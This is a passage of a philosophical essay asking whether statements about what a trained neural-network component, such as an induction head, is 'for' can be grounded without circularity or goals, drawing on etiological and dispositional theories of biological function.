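# Can we say what an AI component is for without circularity and without appeal to goals?

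## What it means to say what a part is for

The heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound as it does so. Biologists and doctors say that pumping is its function and that the sound is a side effect. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities of the body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) still gives his sentence as its first example. A function, in this sense, is what a part is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. The difference is surprisingly hard to define, since the same muscle produces both effects at every beat. Usefulness doesn't distinguish functions from side effects either, because the sound is sometimes useful too. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, mentions a patient whose life is saved because heart sounds alert a doctor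 to a fault in time.

Researchers talk about the parts of trained neural networks in the same way. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that their field aims "to describe the function of different network components". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence" for earlier occurrences of the current word. But networks did not evolve as hearts did, and no engineer planned their parts, so it is less clear which facts could make such statements true.

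### What a definition should deliver

Philosophers who disagree about how to define function mostly agree on what a definition should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three requirements that have become standard, though not everyone accepts them, and Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) uses a similar list of four. Together, the lists require a definition to distinguish function from accident, allow for malfunction, explain something, and fit how scientists use the word.

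Noses hold up glasses, but that is not what they are for. In an example Tugby takes from Edward Feser, bear DNA makes bears large and furry, which makes them suitable mascots for football teams, but biologists care only about the size and the fur. Accidental benefits like these can be quite dependable, as noses have supported glasses for centuries. A definition of what a part is for therefore cannot simply pick out the effects that are regular and helpful.

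A part can malfunction only if it can keep a function that it is failing to perform. In glomerulonephritis, the small filters of the kidney swell, and the kidney can fail to clean the blood. Doctors call the kidney diseased because they still take it to be for cleaning the blood. An elbow does not clean blood either, but it is not defective for that reason, because cleaning blood is not its function. Garson calls function claims normative because they set a standard for what the part is supposed to do. Some philosophers, including Robert Cummins, who published a well-known dispositional account in 1975, reject the requirement that an account of function allow for malfunction. On his approach, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its inner wall lacks that function. A philosopher who takes this view still has to explain what doctors mean by a malfunctioning organ.

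Function claims are also supposed to explain. Tugby recalls a picture of a donkey with its top lip curled, apparently laughing. He thought the pose was an accident until he learnt that the movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones. That explanation can answer either "why is it there?" or "what does it do?" The first question raises an old puzzle. A kidney has to exist before it can filter anything, so its filtering cannot have caused it to exist, yet people cite the filtering to explain why we have kidneys. A definition of function has to show how the filtering can answer that question without treating a later effect as the cause of an earlier event, or else deny that it answers the question at all.

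Biologists treat functions as things to discover and argue over. They have asked whether gazelles leap stiff-legged in response to predators they have detected, and whether early feathers on dinosaurs served for display or for regulating heat. A definition that made all such hypotheses trivially true or untestable would not capture what biologists mean by "function". The definition only has to match their usage roughly, since working scientists are not always careful with the word.

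The first requirement on Tugby's list is a further one, that a definition must identify what in the world makes a true function claim true. This requirement determines the form an answer must take, and three families of answers dominate the discussion.

A dispositional account defines a part's function by what the part can or would do and what that contributes to, without regard to the part's history. On Cummins's version, the heart is for pumping because pumping contributes to the organism's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients to its tissues. An etiological account (from "etiology", the study of causes) defines function by the part's history. On this account, the heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping helps to explain why there are hearts now. A goal-contribution account, which Tugby defends, defines a function as a causal contribution to a goal of the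 system that contains the part.

### Whose goals?

The last of these accounts explicitly mentions goals. Whether the others avoid them depends on what "goal" means, and the word has at least three ordinary uses. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) describes a person walking to the refrigerator with the goal of getting food, an ancient pot with the purpose its makers intended, and a heart with "the goal or function of pumping blood".

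Taken literally, the phrase about the heart means that the heart itself aims at pumping the way the hungry person aims at food. Few people would defend that for a heart or for a piece of a neural network. More often the speaker uses "goal" to mean "function". That is harmless in conversation, but it makes the word useless in a definition. To say that the heart's function is pumping because pumping is its goal would only repeat the claim.

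A goal can also belong to the system that contains the part. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and Tugby counts it as a goal-directed system whose bimetallic strip has the function of gauging temperature. The strip itself needs no goal. The thermostat may not need a mind to have a goal, and researchers have described goal-directed behaviour in purely physical terms since work on feedback in the 1940s.

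Another kind of goal is in the minds of the people who make or use a thing, not in the thing itself. Windscreen wipers are on a car because the manufacturer wanted something to clear water from the glass. Garson observes that a camera malfunctions when it cannot do what the manufacturer made it for.

These senses are easy to confuse, which matters because a definition can avoid one kind of goal and still rely on another. Many philosophers of biology want truth conditions for function claims that refer to no mental facts. That requirement excludes a manufacturer's intentions but still allows goals of the kind a thermostat has. Etiological accounts say that a part "is there because of what it does." Such an account relies on a person's goal if the part is there because a designer foresaw its effect and wanted it, but apparently on nobody's goal if the part is there because of natural selection.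 The formula covers both cases, so one cannot tell from it alone whether an account relies on goals.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

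The weights typically start out as random numbers, and the first predictions are worthless. Engineers then run the network on text whose continuation they already have and compute the training loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the target. For next-token prediction the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The procedure called gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, how fast the loss *L* would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

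*w* ← *w* − λ · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate λ sets the size of the step, and training repeats this step over many batches of text. The rule contains a weight, a step size and a slope, but has no term for any larger part of the network or any job a part might do. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Engineers therefore record that they want a low loss, but usually not what they want a particular part of the network to do.

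Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its results to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers.

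An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. For the current position *j* and each position *i* up to and including it, the head computes a score (K*h*ᵢ) · (Q*h*ⱼ) from their vectors *h*, where K and Q are tables of learned weights. It rescales the scores into attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to one, then adds the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ · OV*h*ᵢ over all *i* to the vector at *j*, where O and V are two more learned tables. A head "attends" to a position only in the sense that the position receives a large attention weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that this calculation has two separable halves, in which K and Q determine where information comes from and O and V determine what gets moved.

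A neuron is a smaller unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related things when a researcher manipulates it. Most neurons are less specific, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that both predict the presence of a concept and affect behaviour connected with it. A feature is often a single direction in the space of possible activity. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. "Component" here means anything in a trained network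 to which people ascribe a function, from a single weight up to a circuit.

### Two heads and a repeated pattern

One small circuit will serve as the test case throughout. When a text contains a token A followed by B, and A later appears again, many transformers raise the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, "sat" becomes more likely. In small models, researchers have traced this behaviour to two attention heads in different layers.

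At first, the vector at each position encodes only the token there and its place in the text. The earlier head, called the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it. At B, it reads A and writes A's identity into B's vector, in a separate region from the one that stores B itself. The vector at B then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.

The later head is the induction head. At the second A, its Q weights extract the identity of the current token. Its K weights extract, for each earlier position, the identity of the preceding token. These match at B, so B gets the high attention score. The head's O and V weights then carry B's identity forward and raise B's score as the next token. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to indirect addressing in a conventional computer, where one step stores a pointer and a later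 step uses it to fetch data.

A single layer is not enough, because B and the second A share no information until an earlier head supplies it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The circuit also does not depend on a stored list of phrases. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no memorised phrase could help to predict. They check whether the head attends to the token that followed the earlier match and whether its output makes that token more likely.

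*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest view of the circuit. The researchers trained a transformer with two layers, one head in each, to read a list of labelled items and then give the label of an item repeated at the end. They could read the mechanism from the weights. In a further simplified version, only three quantities grew large during training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the correct label, and the third passes that label to the output. The loss dropped as the three grew. When the researchers let only these three change, training followed nearly the same course, slightly faster.

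The standard way to find out what a component contributes is ablation, which means removing or overwriting its activity to see what changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and found strong causal evidence that induction heads help small models use earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports clear induction heads in all eight of its small open models, but removing the strongest one had a statistically significant effect in only some of them, and a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the block of neurons in the same layer often did as much damage or more. There is good reason to think that induction heads contribute to copying, but less reason to think that they do it alone.

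This description doesn't yet explain what either head is *for*. The previous-token head copies, in the sense that it writes each token's identity at the next position, but running it also reliably warms the processor. Most people would call the heat a side effect, like the throbbing of the heart, and a definition of function should explain why. It is harder to decide what counts as a malfunction. If the second A is followed by C, the circuit still raises the probability of B, and the prediction gets worse. One could call that a failure, or one could say that both heads did what they are for and the text didn't repeat the earlier pattern. A damaged head that no longer attends to the previous position seems like a different case, but calling it damaged already assumes that it had a function to lose.

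We can also sensibly ask why such heads are there. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built models with a separate device for copying, and the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, against 13 to 15 in ordinary models. This suggests that the heads appear because there is copying to be done, although "because" can mean several things here. Human goals can also vary while the behaviour stays the same. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) isolates the operation of the previous-token head and trains a one-layer network towards an attention pattern that the researchers wrote down beforehand. They wanted precisely this behaviour from this component, whereas in ordinary language-model training the head appears without anyone needing to have thought of it.

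The question is whether anyone can state truth conditions for "this head is for copying" without using functions or goals. Truth conditions are what has to be the case for a sentence to be true, so stating them here means completing the line "this head is for copying if and only if …". The completion may refer to weights, activity, training loss, earlier states of the network, and what happens when someone removes the head. It may not refer to functions, or to goals in any of the senses above, whether the head's, the network's or the engineers'. It also may not use words like "damaged" or "supposed to" if defining them requires functions or goals.

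## Function as selected effect, and the charge that it presupposes functions

Most etiological accounts go back to a short definition that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. It has two conditions, which *Functional explanation*, a course page from the University of Hong Kong, sets out. A part X has the function of doing Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a result of X's being there.

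Pumping meets both conditions for being the heart's function. We have hearts because they pump, and our blood moves because we have hearts. The throbbing sound meets only (b), since nobody has a heart because it throbs. The definition also distinguishes the previous-token head's copying from the heat it produces, since only the copying plausibly explains why the head is there.

Wright's definition is attractive here because it mentions neither functions nor goals, but it is too broad. Suppose a pebble in a stream props up a boulder, and the boulder shelters the pebble from a current that would otherwise carry it off. The pebble is there because it props up the boulder, and it props up the boulder as a result of being there. The pebble therefore meets the definition, even though it isn't for anything.

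The definition also excludes too much, at least if (a) is about the individual part. A heart too defective ever to have pumped cannot be there because it pumps, so it would have no function and could not malfunction. The puzzle about the kidney also returns, because a kidney's own filtering cannot have brought that kidney into existence.

### From the part to its predecessors

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with these problems by looking at a part's predecessors. Your heart is there because earlier hearts pumped. On their selected-effects definition, a token has the function of doing F if and only if earlier tokens of its type did F and natural selection favoured them because they did F. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, writes that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends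 a version she first published in 1984. The definition excludes the pebble, which has no ancestors, and it needs no backward causation, because the earlier hearts pumped before yours existed. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject the theory but describe it as the most widely accepted etiological account in biology.

This definition allows for malfunction because its conditions concern earlier tokens. A heart with a hole in its inner wall may circulate too little blood, but the hearts before it circulated enough, and selection favoured them for it. The defective heart therefore keeps the function it fails to perform. Millikan's main complaint about definitions that ignore history is that they cannot deal properly with such cases. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* repeats her more extreme example of sperm, which are there to fertilise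 eggs although most never do. Tokens can have a function that hardly any of them perform, provided that the few successes explain why there are more tokens.

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, showed that philosophers had been treating two definitions of "selected effect" as one. He begins with segregation distorter, a gene in fruit flies. In a male with one copy, the gene disables sperm that lack it, so 95 to 99 per cent of his working sperm carry it. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disabling the other sperm explains why the gene is still around, yet biologists do not call this the gene's function. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore also required that a part's effect must have contributed to the fitness of the organism containing it, meaning the organism's ability to survive and reproduce.

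Buller calls the definition with this addition the strong theory. It requires that earlier tokens contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by doing F, and that selection favoured them over alternatives for that reason. Rival variants must therefore have existed in a common environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, we can't infer anything about their relative strength. Buller's weak theory requires only that the trait is hereditary and that, by doing F, it contributed to the ancestors' fitness and so to its own reproduction. Suppose that some bodily process needed for making sperm has never varied, because the necessary mutation never occurred, so there were no alternatives for it to be selected over. The process has a function on the weak theory, which Buller prefers, but not on the strong theory.

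On either theory, something has to determine which effect made the contribution. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy. Every bear that survived because its coat was warm also carried the weight, so counting survivors cannot show which effect helped. Elliott Sober marks the difference by saying that there was selection *for* warm coats but only selection *of* heavy ones, because the warmth helped to keep bears alive and the weight did not. Buller argues that the only well-developed way philosophers have to describe such a causal contribution is to apply Cummins's dispositional account to the ancestors. The selected-effects definition thus relies on functions in Cummins's sense. This doesn't make it circular, because Cummins defines his functions without mentioning selection or what a part is supposed to do.

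### Nanay's argument

The charge of circularity is about something else, the requirement that the earlier tokens belong to the same type. Selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, but this matters to the lump of muscle in your chest only if the lump is a heart. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, asks what makes it one. With its last step written out, his argument runs:

1. Whether a token has the function of doing F depends on its type, because the definition refers to what earlier tokens of that type did.
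2. A token's type depends, at least partly, on its function.
3. So the definition explains a token's function by a fact that the token's function helps to explain.
4. A definition that does this is circular, and cannot tell us what functions are.

Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the circularity as two explanations. An organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart, and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. The organ is a heart because it has the function of pumping blood.

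Neander, one of Nanay's opponents, had already accepted premise 2. She had written that "most biological categories are only definable in functional terms", and Tyler Burge had said much the same of hearts. Nanay uses the argument against every account, historical or not, that explains one token's function by what other tokens of its type did, do or will do. His own alternative refers only to the token itself.

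The argument depends mainly on premise 2, so Nanay tests it against other ways of sorting parts into types. Shape fails because hearts differ greatly in shape between species, and even within one species a malformed heart is still a heart. Sorting parts by what they actually do fails too, because a badly malformed heart may not do what hearts do. Nanay concludes that a part's type must depend on what the part is supposed to do, but that would follow only if sorting by descent also failed.

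Biologists call two parts homologous when they descend from the same ancestral part. A malformed heart is homologous to a sound one because they share the same ancestry. Nanay objects that homology groups parts too broadly. An eagle's wings are homologous to the forelegs of an ancient amphibian. If both belong to one type, and selection favoured earlier members of the type for crawling, then the eagle's wings have the function of crawling.

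Nanay argues that counting only recent homologues does not keep function out of the definition of type. We would put the eagle's eyes in the same type as the amphibian's eyes, although the two animals are just as far apart in time as they were in the forelimb case. Selection on forelimbs changed along the way, while selection on eyes did not. So "recent", he says, means "from the period when selection favoured the part for the same thing". He takes this to be the same as "having the same etiological function", which would make the definition of type depend on function again.

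That last step doesn't show that the definition is circular. What earlier forelimbs were selected for is a fact about which animals lived, which bred, and why. The selected-effects definition uses this fact to explain function. Someone can also use it to sort forelimbs into types without using function to explain anything. Similarly, a date of birth fixes both a person's age and their star sign, but neither explains the other. For the charge of circularity to succeed, Nanay would have to show that the facts about selection themselves depend on functions.

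### Descent in place of function

Paul Griffiths had noticed the danger well before 2010. As Capraru reports, he argued that theorists should keep the selected-effects definition but apply it to homological categories such as "vertebrate heart", which biologists can identify without mentioning function. He thereby denied premise 2. In 2006 he applied this approach to the hard case, arguing that a malformed heart is a heart because it develops through the same mechanisms as other hearts of its species, regardless of its shape or performance. We may still need the history of selection to explain why it counts as *malformed*, but that is a separate question.

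Neander and Alex Rosenberg objected in 2009 that developmental mechanisms also change a good deal over time, and that we can call them the same mechanisms only because they keep the same functions. If they are right, Griffiths has moved the problem from the heart to whatever builds the heart. His denial of premise 2 therefore holds only if someone can say what makes a mechanism the same without saying what it is for.

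Kiritani (2011), in *Function and Modality*, grants Nanay that two tokens belong to one type when they are homologues that selection favoured for doing the same thing, but he denies that this uses the notion of function the etiologist is trying to define. The etiologist is defining what a part ought to do, whereas a function in Cummins's sense is something a part does that contributes to a capacity of its organism. Sea turtles dig nests with their flippers, which helps them reproduce, so digging is a function of the flippers in Cummins's sense. But selection did not favour flippers for digging, so digging is not their function in the etiological sense. If types depend on functions only in Cummins's sense, premise 2 is true but irrelevant to premise 1, and the argument equivocates on "function". In a second reply, *Modality and Function*, Kiritani (2011) repeats that typing by homology does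 not rely on what a trait ought to do.

This works well for past hearts, which pumped. It works less well for a malformed heart that cannot pump, because that heart does not have the function of pumping in Cummins's sense either. If every member of the type had to have that function, the malformed heart would not belong to the type and so could not malfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies has argued more generally that historical accounts make malfunction impossible. Kiritani can avoid this result by counting a token as a member of the type because its ancestors pumped, whether or not it pumps itself. But then descent makes the malformed heart a heart, and Cummins's functions only describe what its ancestors did. Kiritani is right that premise 2 is ambiguous, but he still needs Griffiths's idea for malformed tokens, which are the ones that made Nanay's argument persuasive.

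### Lineages in place of types

Neander and Rosenberg (2012), in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*, answered Nanay by denying premise 1. They hold that a token's function depends on its place in a lineage, a chain of tokens linked by descent, rather than on its type. Your heart and your mother's heart, for example, belong to the same lineage. Selection divides the lineage into stretches. If there was selection for doing F along a stretch, the tokens in that stretch have the function of doing F. Because of that selection, they also count as one type.

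On this account, the lineage from the amphibian's foreleg to the eagle's wing divides where selection for flying replaced selection for crawling. The lineage of the eyes has no such division, so the eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye can share a type. Nobody has to decide how recent a "recent ancestor" must be. Selection fixes both types and functions. Philosophers say that the two "co-supervene" on selection, meaning that neither can differ unless the selection differs. The boundaries will often be blurred, since a limb can be under selection for two things at once while one use gives way to another. If a definition makes function unclear in such a period, it is probably correct to do so.

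Nanay (2012), in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, replied that nobody can identify a lineage without talking about types. To say that his heart is on the same lineage as his mother's, he argues, he must already identify an organ in her body as a heart, a token of the same type as his own. If hearts are hearts because of their function, then the account is still circular, because identifying the lineage presupposes the function that the lineage was meant to explain.

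The reply confuses how we identify the members of a lineage with what makes them members. Someone identifying the organ in your mother that came before your heart will naturally call it "her heart". You might likewise identify your great-grandmother in a photograph as the woman in the hat, though the hat did not make her your great-grandmother. Nanay can still fairly ask what connects the two hearts, because organs do not copy themselves. A child grows from a fertilised egg that contains no heart, and the same egg also gives rise to the liver.

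Capraru argues that developmental mechanisms supply the missing connection. Your heart is on the same lineage as your mother's because the mechanisms that made yours descend from the mechanisms that made hers. Biologists can describe this inheritance in terms of genes, egg and sperm cells, signals between cells and chemical switches, without mentioning what any of these is for. The mechanisms may change beyond recognition over millions of years, but they change very little from one generation to the next.

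He then relies on the fact that being on the same lineage is transitive. If one kidney is on the same lineage as a second, and the second is on the same lineage as a third, then so are the first and third. We can therefore link your kidney to that of a primate ten million years ago by linking yours to your parents', theirs to your grandparents', and so on back, without comparing the first and last directly.

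This gives Capraru an answer to three arguments that Neander and Rosenberg made before 2012 for the claim that homology often depends on function. First, Neander argued that the small bones of the mammalian ear, which are homologous to the jaw bones of reptiles and the gill arches of jawless fish, form a distinct category partly because of their role in hearing. Capraru answers that she may be right, but that nobody needs to define ear bones to link yours to your parents'. Second, Neander argued that categories with malformed members must involve a history of selection, since only that history can determine what counts as malformed. Capraru sides with Griffiths and says that a malformed heart belongs to the lineage because of how it came about. Third, Rosenberg and Neander argued in 2009 that a mechanism can replace nearly all its genes over a long period and still produce the same structure,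 in which case only its functions seem to have stayed the same. Capraru replies that no mechanism replaces all its genes in a single generation. If one did, he thinks, it would not have descended from the parents' mechanism in any clear sense.

With these links in place, the denial of premise 1 seems to hold, though it needs some tidying. If sameness of lineage also holds between cousins, an eagle's wing is on the same lineage as a lizard's foreleg, because both go back to a common ancestor. But the wing's function depends only on what happened among its own ancestors, so the definition needs the relation between parent and offspring.

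It is also not always obvious which part of the offspring continues which part of the parent. Flies normally have a pair of wings and a pair of small balancing organs, called halteres, behind them. Some mutant flies grow a second pair of wings where the halteres should be. These extra wings continue the parents' halteres and are for balancing if we go by position, but they continue the parents' wings and are for flying if we go by the mechanisms that built them. Capraru's criterion supports the second answer, and a biologist could reach it by finding out which genes were active in the tissue, without asking what wings are for. A harder case might have no definite answer, which would make some functions indeterminate but would not make their definition circular.

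More generally, *Sameness in Biology* argues that the leading accounts of what grounds homology have all failed. Capraru doesn't need a general theory, only homology between one generation and the next. But his whole reply depends on that, and "sufficiently consistent between consecutive generations" is a rough standard.

### A regress of hearts

In 2022, Geoff Keeling and Niall Paterson questioned premise 4 of the argument. They think Nanay has shown at most that the definition is circular, and that the circularity may be harmless. They still think the selected-effects definition is false, because its reliance on types leads to a vicious regress.

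Under premise 2, for example, an organ is a heart only if it has the function of pumping. Under the selected-effects definition, it has this function only if selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. Together, these imply that an organ is a heart only if there were earlier hearts. The same condition applies to those earlier hearts, so there could have been no first heart, yet hearts have not always existed.

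One can prove that this is fatal. Take a single line of descent and number its organs from the first one that pumped, which gets the number 0. Assume that every organ in the line pumped, and that pumping helped its owner to survive and breed in just the way the definition requires. Write H(*n*) for "organ *n* is a heart" and F(*n*) for "organ *n* has the function of pumping". The two suppositions, in their full form, are then:

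H(*n*) if and only if F(*n*)

F(*n*) if and only if H(*m*) for some *m* < *n*

No organ comes before organ 0, so F(0) is false, and therefore so is H(0). Organ 1 has only organ 0 before it, and organ 0 is not a heart, so F(1) and H(1) are false as well. The same reasoning applies to every later organ. It follows that there have never been any hearts and that nothing has the function of pumping.

A country whose only citizenship rule was that the children of citizens are citizens would have the same problem. It would have no citizens, however many children were born there. Real countries avoid this with a separate rule for the first citizens.

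The proof also shows how the regress differs from the circle. If the line of organs had no beginning, the two suppositions would allow either that every organ is a heart or that none is. The definition would then leave open whether the organs are hearts, a fault one might accept or repair by adding facts. Once the line has a beginning, the definition wrongly implies that none of them is a heart.

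Keeling and Paterson conclude that any etiological account that refers to types is false. The regress as set out here supports only the narrower conclusion that the selected-effects definition cannot be combined with purely functional types. The regress needs premise 2 at every generation, including the first. Griffiths sorts hearts by development, so he can count organ 0 as an early heart that did not yet have a function, and the series can start there. Someone could also include the first organs in the type because of what they did, and later organs because they descended from the first. Neander's remark about biological categories suggests that she came close to combining the selected-effects definition with purely functional types in 1991, and her move to lineages in 2012 avoids doing so.

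### An account without types

Keeling and Paterson's own solution is to keep the appeal to history and remove the types. They argue that this is better than defining function by present dispositions, which in their view either makes malfunction impossible or gives parts far too many functions. A definition of the kind they favour, which refers only to tokens, might run as follows:

A token *x* has the function of doing F if and only if *x* descends from tokens that did F, their doing F contributed to the fitness of the organisms that had them, and this contribution helps explain why *x* exists.

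Fitness here means inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. Keeling and Paterson follow Buller, whose weak theory needs only a sense of fitness in which a part contributes if it plays a causal role in its owner's survival, mating or fertility, whether or not some rival part would have done so less well. They use this account to answer the possible objection that the theory still relies on types, since fitness is often a comparison between rival variants, and calling parts variants already sorts them into kinds.

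This definition stops the regress. Organ 0 has no ancestors that pumped, so it has no function. Organ 1 descends from organ 0, which did pump, so organ 1 has the function of pumping. It doesn't matter whether organ 0 was a heart. A malformed heart also has this function, because its ancestors pumped. Making a throbbing sound is not a function, because it did nothing for the ancestors' fitness.

A drawback of this definition is that a new part has no function in the first organism that has it, however useful it is. Etiological accounts have a more famous consequence of the same kind. If an accident in a swamp produced an exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate's heart would pump but have no function. Nanay finds this result worrying and counts avoiding it as an advantage of his own theory. Capraru accepts that the duplicate's parts have no functions. Neither case gives any reason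 to think the definition circular, so the drawback is acceptable for the present question.

The phrase "from which *x* descends" must mean more than "exists because of". Your mother's liver contributed to her fitness by removing toxins from her blood. This also helps to explain why your heart exists, because without it she would not have lived to have you. If "descends from" meant only "exists because of", your heart would therefore have the function of removing toxins. The definition needs the narrower links that Capraru describes, which run from the mechanisms that built your mother's heart to those that built yours. An account that does without types of part therefore still needs some way of matching a part to its own predecessors.

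Parts can also lose their functions. Ostrich wings are no longer for flying, but the definition above implies that they still are, because distant ancestors of the ostrich flew and their flying helps to explain why ostriches have wings. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru again ascribes functions directly to tokens, and he says that no etiological theorist has yet explained how a function can be lost. His own solution adds a clause about states that the organism adjusts itself to reach. He takes the idea from older theories that called such states goals, so his clause appeals to the kind of goals a thermostat has, though he gives them another name.

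A less ambitious repair counts only contributions that ancestors made recently. The ostrich's recent ancestors did not fly, so its wings are not for flying. This repair avoids Nanay's objection that "recent" would have to reach back to the ancient amphibian for eyes but not for forelimbs. It had to reach back that far only because he wanted the eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye to belong to one type. Without types, the eagle's eye gets its function from the eyes of recent eagles.

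"Recent" is still vague. A definition could name a number of generations, but any number would look arbitrary. Even so, the requirement makes it clearer which evidence is relevant. Nanay cites the human appendix as an example of a part without a function, because it has not contributed to our survival recently. Capraru mentions researchers who suggest that it shelters helpful bacteria during gut infections. The two sides disagree about what appendixes have done for people in the recent past, and biologists can investigate that without first agreeing on what an appendix is for.

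The repaired definition refers to effects, fitness, descent and a period of time. None of these obviously presupposes what a part is for, unless fitness implicitly involves a goal. Hearts have a line of descent through reproduction. An induction head in a network trained once has earlier states but no parent heads. The definition can apply to it only if those earlier states, or something else in the training, can take the place of ancestors.

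## Function as present disposition, and the regress of containing systems

An induction head is not descended from earlier heads, but researchers can study what it does now without knowing how it came to be there. Dispositional accounts rely only on present facts of this kind, so they imply that the swamp duplicate's heart is for pumping just as yours is. But every part can do a great many things, and these accounts need some way other than the part's history to pick out which of them it is for.

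### Cummins's definition

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that earlier philosophers were wrong to assume that we attribute a function to something, such as the heart, in order to explain why it is there. The circulation of the blood only lets us infer that something moves the blood, and that could be an artificial pump. A heart's pumping also does not cause the heart to be there.

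Cummins does not think that natural selection supplies the missing cause. Some single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. Marine species have it too, although their problem is too little water. Both have the chamber because they inherited a genetic plan that specifies it, and selection can eliminate such plans but cannot rewrite them. This argument works well for an individual, which inherits its plan whatever the plan is good for, but it is less convincing for a population, because eliminating rival plans helps explain why so many of the survivors have the chamber.

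Cummins's own view is that what a part does explains what the system around it can do. He gives the example of an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine can do one simpler task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that we mention when we explain how the line makes its product. The definition generalises this. In a system *s*, a part *x* has the function of φ-ing, relative to an analysis A of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if

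(a) *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*, and

(b) A appropriately and adequately accounts for *s*'s capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*.

The Greek letters stand for activities. In the usual example, *x* is the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, φ-ing is pumping, and ψ-ing is transporting food, oxygen and waste. *A* is the textbook physiological account of how blood circulates.

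An analysis in this sense breaks a capacity down into simpler ones and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original capacity, much as a flow chart or circuit diagram does. Many explanations are not analyses. For example, we can explain that some objects rise in water because they weigh less than the water they displace, which applies a general law without dividing the object into parts that do different things.

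The definition mentions neither functions nor goals. It also gives the right result for redundant parts. Ernest Nagel proposed that a part has a function only if the system could not do without it. Cummins replies that his left kidney is for removing waste from his blood, even though his right kidney could do that alone. On his definition the left kidney has this function, because an account of how his body removes waste includes what both kidneys do.

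### Noises and rainbows

The definition seems to admit too much, as Cummins shows with the heart's sound. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, and together they make a general circulatory noise. The heart makes this noise throb, and the noise can vary in tempo because the heart can beat at different rates. This account is true and has the form of an analysis. If ψ-ing is making the circulatory noise and φ-ing is throbbing, the heart seems to be for throbbing.

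Cummins relies on the word "appropriately" to exclude such cases. He thinks the value of an analysis depends on how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, how much they differ from it in kind, and how complex the parts' organisation is. The analysis of the noise does badly because it explains a noise by smaller noises that merely occur together. He writes that talk of functions in such a case is "comparatively strained and pointless". He admits that this makes the difference between functions and side effects a matter of degree, which he calls philosophically disappointing.

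Other unwanted cases are harder to dismiss. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, object that on a view like Cummins's, mists could be for making rainbows, a claim any physicist would reject. Water droplets bend and reflect sunlight at angles that differ slightly between colours, and many droplets together produce a coloured arc. This explains a striking effect by simple capacities of a different kind. Cummins could reply that the droplets need hardly any organisation, because any droplets in the right part of the sky will do.

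This reply fails for an example that Cummins himself uses against his predecessors, that the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. A medical account of this vulnerability begins with the appendix's capacity to become blocked and continues with swelling, bacterial growth and the immune response. Nothing in Cummins's three measures of a worthwhile analysis counts against this account, since the steps are simpler than the illness, differ from it in kind and depend on one another in a complex way. Relative to this analysis, the appendix therefore has the function of becoming blocked, though hardly any doctor would say so.

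### The regress

An obvious repair is to restrict which capacities of the system matter. The circulatory system is for transporting things and is not for making a noise, so perhaps a part's functions are only its contributions to what the system is for. Cummins considers this proposal before he gives his own definition, and thinks that most earlier theories amount to it. In a simplified form, it is:

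A part *x* of a system *s* has the function of φ-ing if and only if *x*'s presence in *s* causes φ-ing, and this effect helps *s* perform one of its functions.

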